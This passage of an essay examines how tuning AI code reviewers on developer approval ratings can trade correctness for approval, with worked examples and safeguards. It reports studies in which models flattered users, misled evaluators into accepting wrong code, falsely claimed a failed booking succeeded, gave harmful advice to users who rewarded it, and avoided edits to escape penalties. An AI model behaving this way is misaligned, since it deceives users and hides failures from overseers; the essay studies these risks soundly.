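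Using code changes as a training signal can also favour trivial comments. *BitsAI-CR* reports that developers at ByteDance changed the flagged lines after 31.5% of comments about spelling, but after 11.5% of warnings about SQL injection. A model trained on that data would learn to favour spelling comments. The SQL figure is also very imprecise. The published percentages suggest that it represents 3 changes after 26 comments, which gives a 95% interval of 4% to 29%. Serious problems are often rare, so a team may have the least data about the most important categories.

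None of the four companies reports its gain as a rise in correctness:

| System | Reported result | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Filter (Greptile) | From 19% to over 55% | Comments addressed before merging |
| Learned rules (Zhao) | From 52% to 78%, before the rules took effect | Reported bugs resolved before merging |
| Category suppression (Roy Choudhary and colleagues) | 75% and 65%, with no earlier figures | Rated comments marked useful, and comments addressed |
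| Ranker (Atlassian) | From about 33% to about 40% after retraining | Comments followed by a change to the same line |

### Higher approval, fewer bugs

In this invented example, an AI reviewer posts 1,000 comments a month and developers rate all of them. They approve of only 40% of its comments about concurrency (code that does several things at once), partly because the bugs are hard to confirm. But those comments find 30 of the 40 serious bugs that the reviewer catches. The team suppresses the category:

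| | Comments | Thumbs up | Approval rate | Serious bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrency | 200 | 80 | 40% | 30 |
| Everything else | 800 | 640 | 80% | 10 |
| Total before suppression | 1,000 | 720 | 72% | 40 |
| Total after suppression | 800 | 640 | 80% | 10 |

The approval rate rises by 8 points while the number of serious bugs found falls by three-quarters. Nothing in the ratings reveals the loss.

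Before removing the category, the team could compare the time developers spend dismissing its comments with the bugs it finds. Developers reject 120 concurrency comments a month. If each takes 5 minutes to dismiss, that is 10 hours for 30 serious bugs, or 20 minutes per bug, which most teams would gladly accept. A higher confidence threshold might also be enough. Suppose dropping the least confident half of the concurrency comments loses 20 thumbs up and 5 serious bugs. The approval rate would be 700/900, or 78%, and the reviewer would still find 35 of the 40 bugs.

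### CodeRabbit's case against emoji ratings

In *Why emojis suck for reinforcement learning*, Loker (2025) argues that CodeRabbit's competitors shouldn't train AI reviewers on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs up could mean that the comment caught a bug, was clearly written or sounded friendly. A model rewarded for thumbs up will improve whichever of these is easiest, so it may open with "Nice work!", hedge its suggestions and avoid raising serious design problems. Loker adds that teams want different things, so training on everyone's ratings produces generic comments.

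CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in this argument. The article ends by promoting its Learnings feature, which stores developers' explanations as written instructions and applies them to later reviews. Loker gives no measurements of an AI reviewer trained on thumbs. He predicts that such a reviewer would nitpick about formatting because nobody objects, but Greptile and Uber found that developers rated nitpicks poorly. Loker prefers to learn from whether developers apply a suggestion, but at ByteDance, developers applied spelling comments more often than security warnings.

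His main evidence is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's model, which made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. Loker writes that the update "leaned too hard" on thumbs. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a more complex explanation. The update added thumbs as an extra reward signal in training, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that thumbs probably amplified the problem. It still calls thumbs data "often useful". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier that week, had put more emphasis on the company's focus on short-term feedback.

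Loker is therefore right that thumbs contributed, but he overstates how much is known about their role. The way OpenAI tested the update may be more relevant to code review. Before launch, the company ran a live trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. OpenAI's usual measures for such trials include thumbs. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. A model trained to win thumbs up should do well in a test that counts them, so such a test is poor protection against this kind of failure.

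A team can also combine thumbs with explanations. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to grade developers' feedback from 0 to 5, based on whether the feedback identifies a specific problem with the review comment. The model then rewrites the feedback as a one-sentence critique, and the researchers use these critiques to train a model judge.

### Experiments on optimising for approval

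Controlled studies of other tasks show that Loker's concern is reasonable. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes training a small model to write programs that people would judge correct. Human evaluators typically ran two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. Ten students then had up to 10 minutes to judge each program. Training the model raised the students' approval rate by 14.3 percentage points but barely improved correctness, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points.

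If developers began accepting more of an AI reviewer's false comments, the change would be hard to notice. If a quarter of its comments are false and the acceptance rate for those rises by 18.3 percentage points, the overall approval rate rises by 4.6 points even though the comments are no more accurate.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested the idea on real users of Meta's chatbot. They trained two models partly to attract "Love" reactions, giving those reactions more weight in one than in the other, and randomly assigned users to one of these or to a baseline model:

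| Weight on "Love" reactions | Change in reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often react with a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so the 9.7% rise is roughly 100 extra reactions per million prompts. That could be due to chance, especially if some users react often. The 28% rise is much clearer. The model that predicted hearts during training was very accurate at predicting which chatbot would get more of them (a correlation of 0.95 across 10 versions), but it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

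Training on user feedback is most dangerous when users can't see whether the model succeeded. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had worked. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the first model learned to talk users out of booking instead. In a task resembling therapy, a model learned to give harmful advice to the 2% of users who would reward it, while treating the rest normally. Standard tests for flattery often missed these changes.

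In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models each night on simulated users' reactions to their work. In a shopping task, users could see what the model had bought. With the best method for interpreting their reactions, four of five models stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes for two weeks, but later declined. In a customer service task, users couldn't see whether the job was done, and 80% of the examples the models learned from were failures that the customer had thanked them for. In code review, developers can easily check a comment about a misspelt name, but they may never learn whether a warning about a rare crash was right.

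A model can also learn to avoid negative feedback by doing less. Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on real users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that edits were becoming less frequent and changed the reward. An AI reviewer trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could similarly learn not to report problems that developers might dispute.

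These results apply most directly to training that changes how a model writes. Filters like Greptile's and Uber's don't rewrite comments, so they can't teach a model to flatter, but they can still select comments that are already persuasive and remove valuable ones.

### Where ratings are the right guide

Most of what rating-based filters remove is a matter of taste. If a team doesn't want comments about import order, no independent fact can show that it is mistaken, and its ratings are the best available evidence of what it wants. By Greptile's count, nits outnumbered incorrect comments by about 40 to 1, so using ratings to remove nits makes sense even if the same ratings are a poor guide to correctness.

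Developers may also be more likely to read the good comments if the reviewer makes fewer poor ones. Greptile and ByteDance both found that developers who get too many comments ignore all of them, including correct ones that could have prevented bugs.

Whether that benefit outweighs the loss depends on which comments the team removes. In the example above, suppose developers read only half of the comments, so they see 20 of the 40 serious bugs. If the team suppresses concurrency comments, developers can see at most 10, even if they read every remaining comment. But if the team suppresses a style category that contains only 1 of the 40, developers need to read just over 51% of the remaining comments to see 20 again.

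### Safeguards

Ratings alone shouldn't be enough to suppress comments about security and correctness. According to Greptile's documentation, its system can learn to suppress comments on subjects such as style, naming and import order, but not on security flaws, memory leaks, infinite loops or null pointer errors. This exemption needs a limit, because developers will also stop reading the comments if too many security warnings are false. When a category is poorly rated, a team can label about 50 of its comments as correct or incorrect and suppress the category only if few are correct. The team should also check the classifier that sorts comments into categories, because a bug report misclassified as a style comment loses the exemption.

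**Teams should keep showing a small random share of suppressed comments.** This lets a type of comment recover from unlucky early ratings and helps the team estimate how many real bugs the filter hides. If the team in the example shows 5% of its suppressed concurrency comments, developers see 10 a month. At a 10% feedback rate, those 10 would get only one rating, so somebody should check each of them against the code. Over six months, the team would check 60 comments and might find 9 serious bugs. Since the 60 are a 5% sample, the team would estimate 180 serious bugs in the whole category. If developers find even a few extra comments annoying, the team can check the random share without posting it.

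**Success is best measured on data that wasn't used for tuning.** On the tuning data, the winner's curse can make a useless change look like progress. Suppose 20 categories all have a true approval rate of 75%, and each has 25 ratings. Filtering out the five with the lowest scores would raise the approval rate calculated from those same ratings by about 3.5 points on average, but the rate on new comments wouldn't change. A better test is to leave the filter off for a random group of developers and compare them with the rest over the following weeks.

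New ratings solve only part of the problem, because developers may misjudge new comments in the same way as old ones. The team also needs a measure that doesn't depend on approval, such as an audit of correctness or a set of planted bugs. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes 15 versions of a Meta social chatbot, shows how a second measure can help. A model trained to predict preferences in users' conversations favoured version 12 over its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal conversations favoured it only 43.7% of the time. In a live trial, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a score above 65% as a sign that they may have optimised too far. A team tuning an AI reviewer could investigate whenever the reviewer's approval rate rises but the number of planted bugs it finds doesn't.
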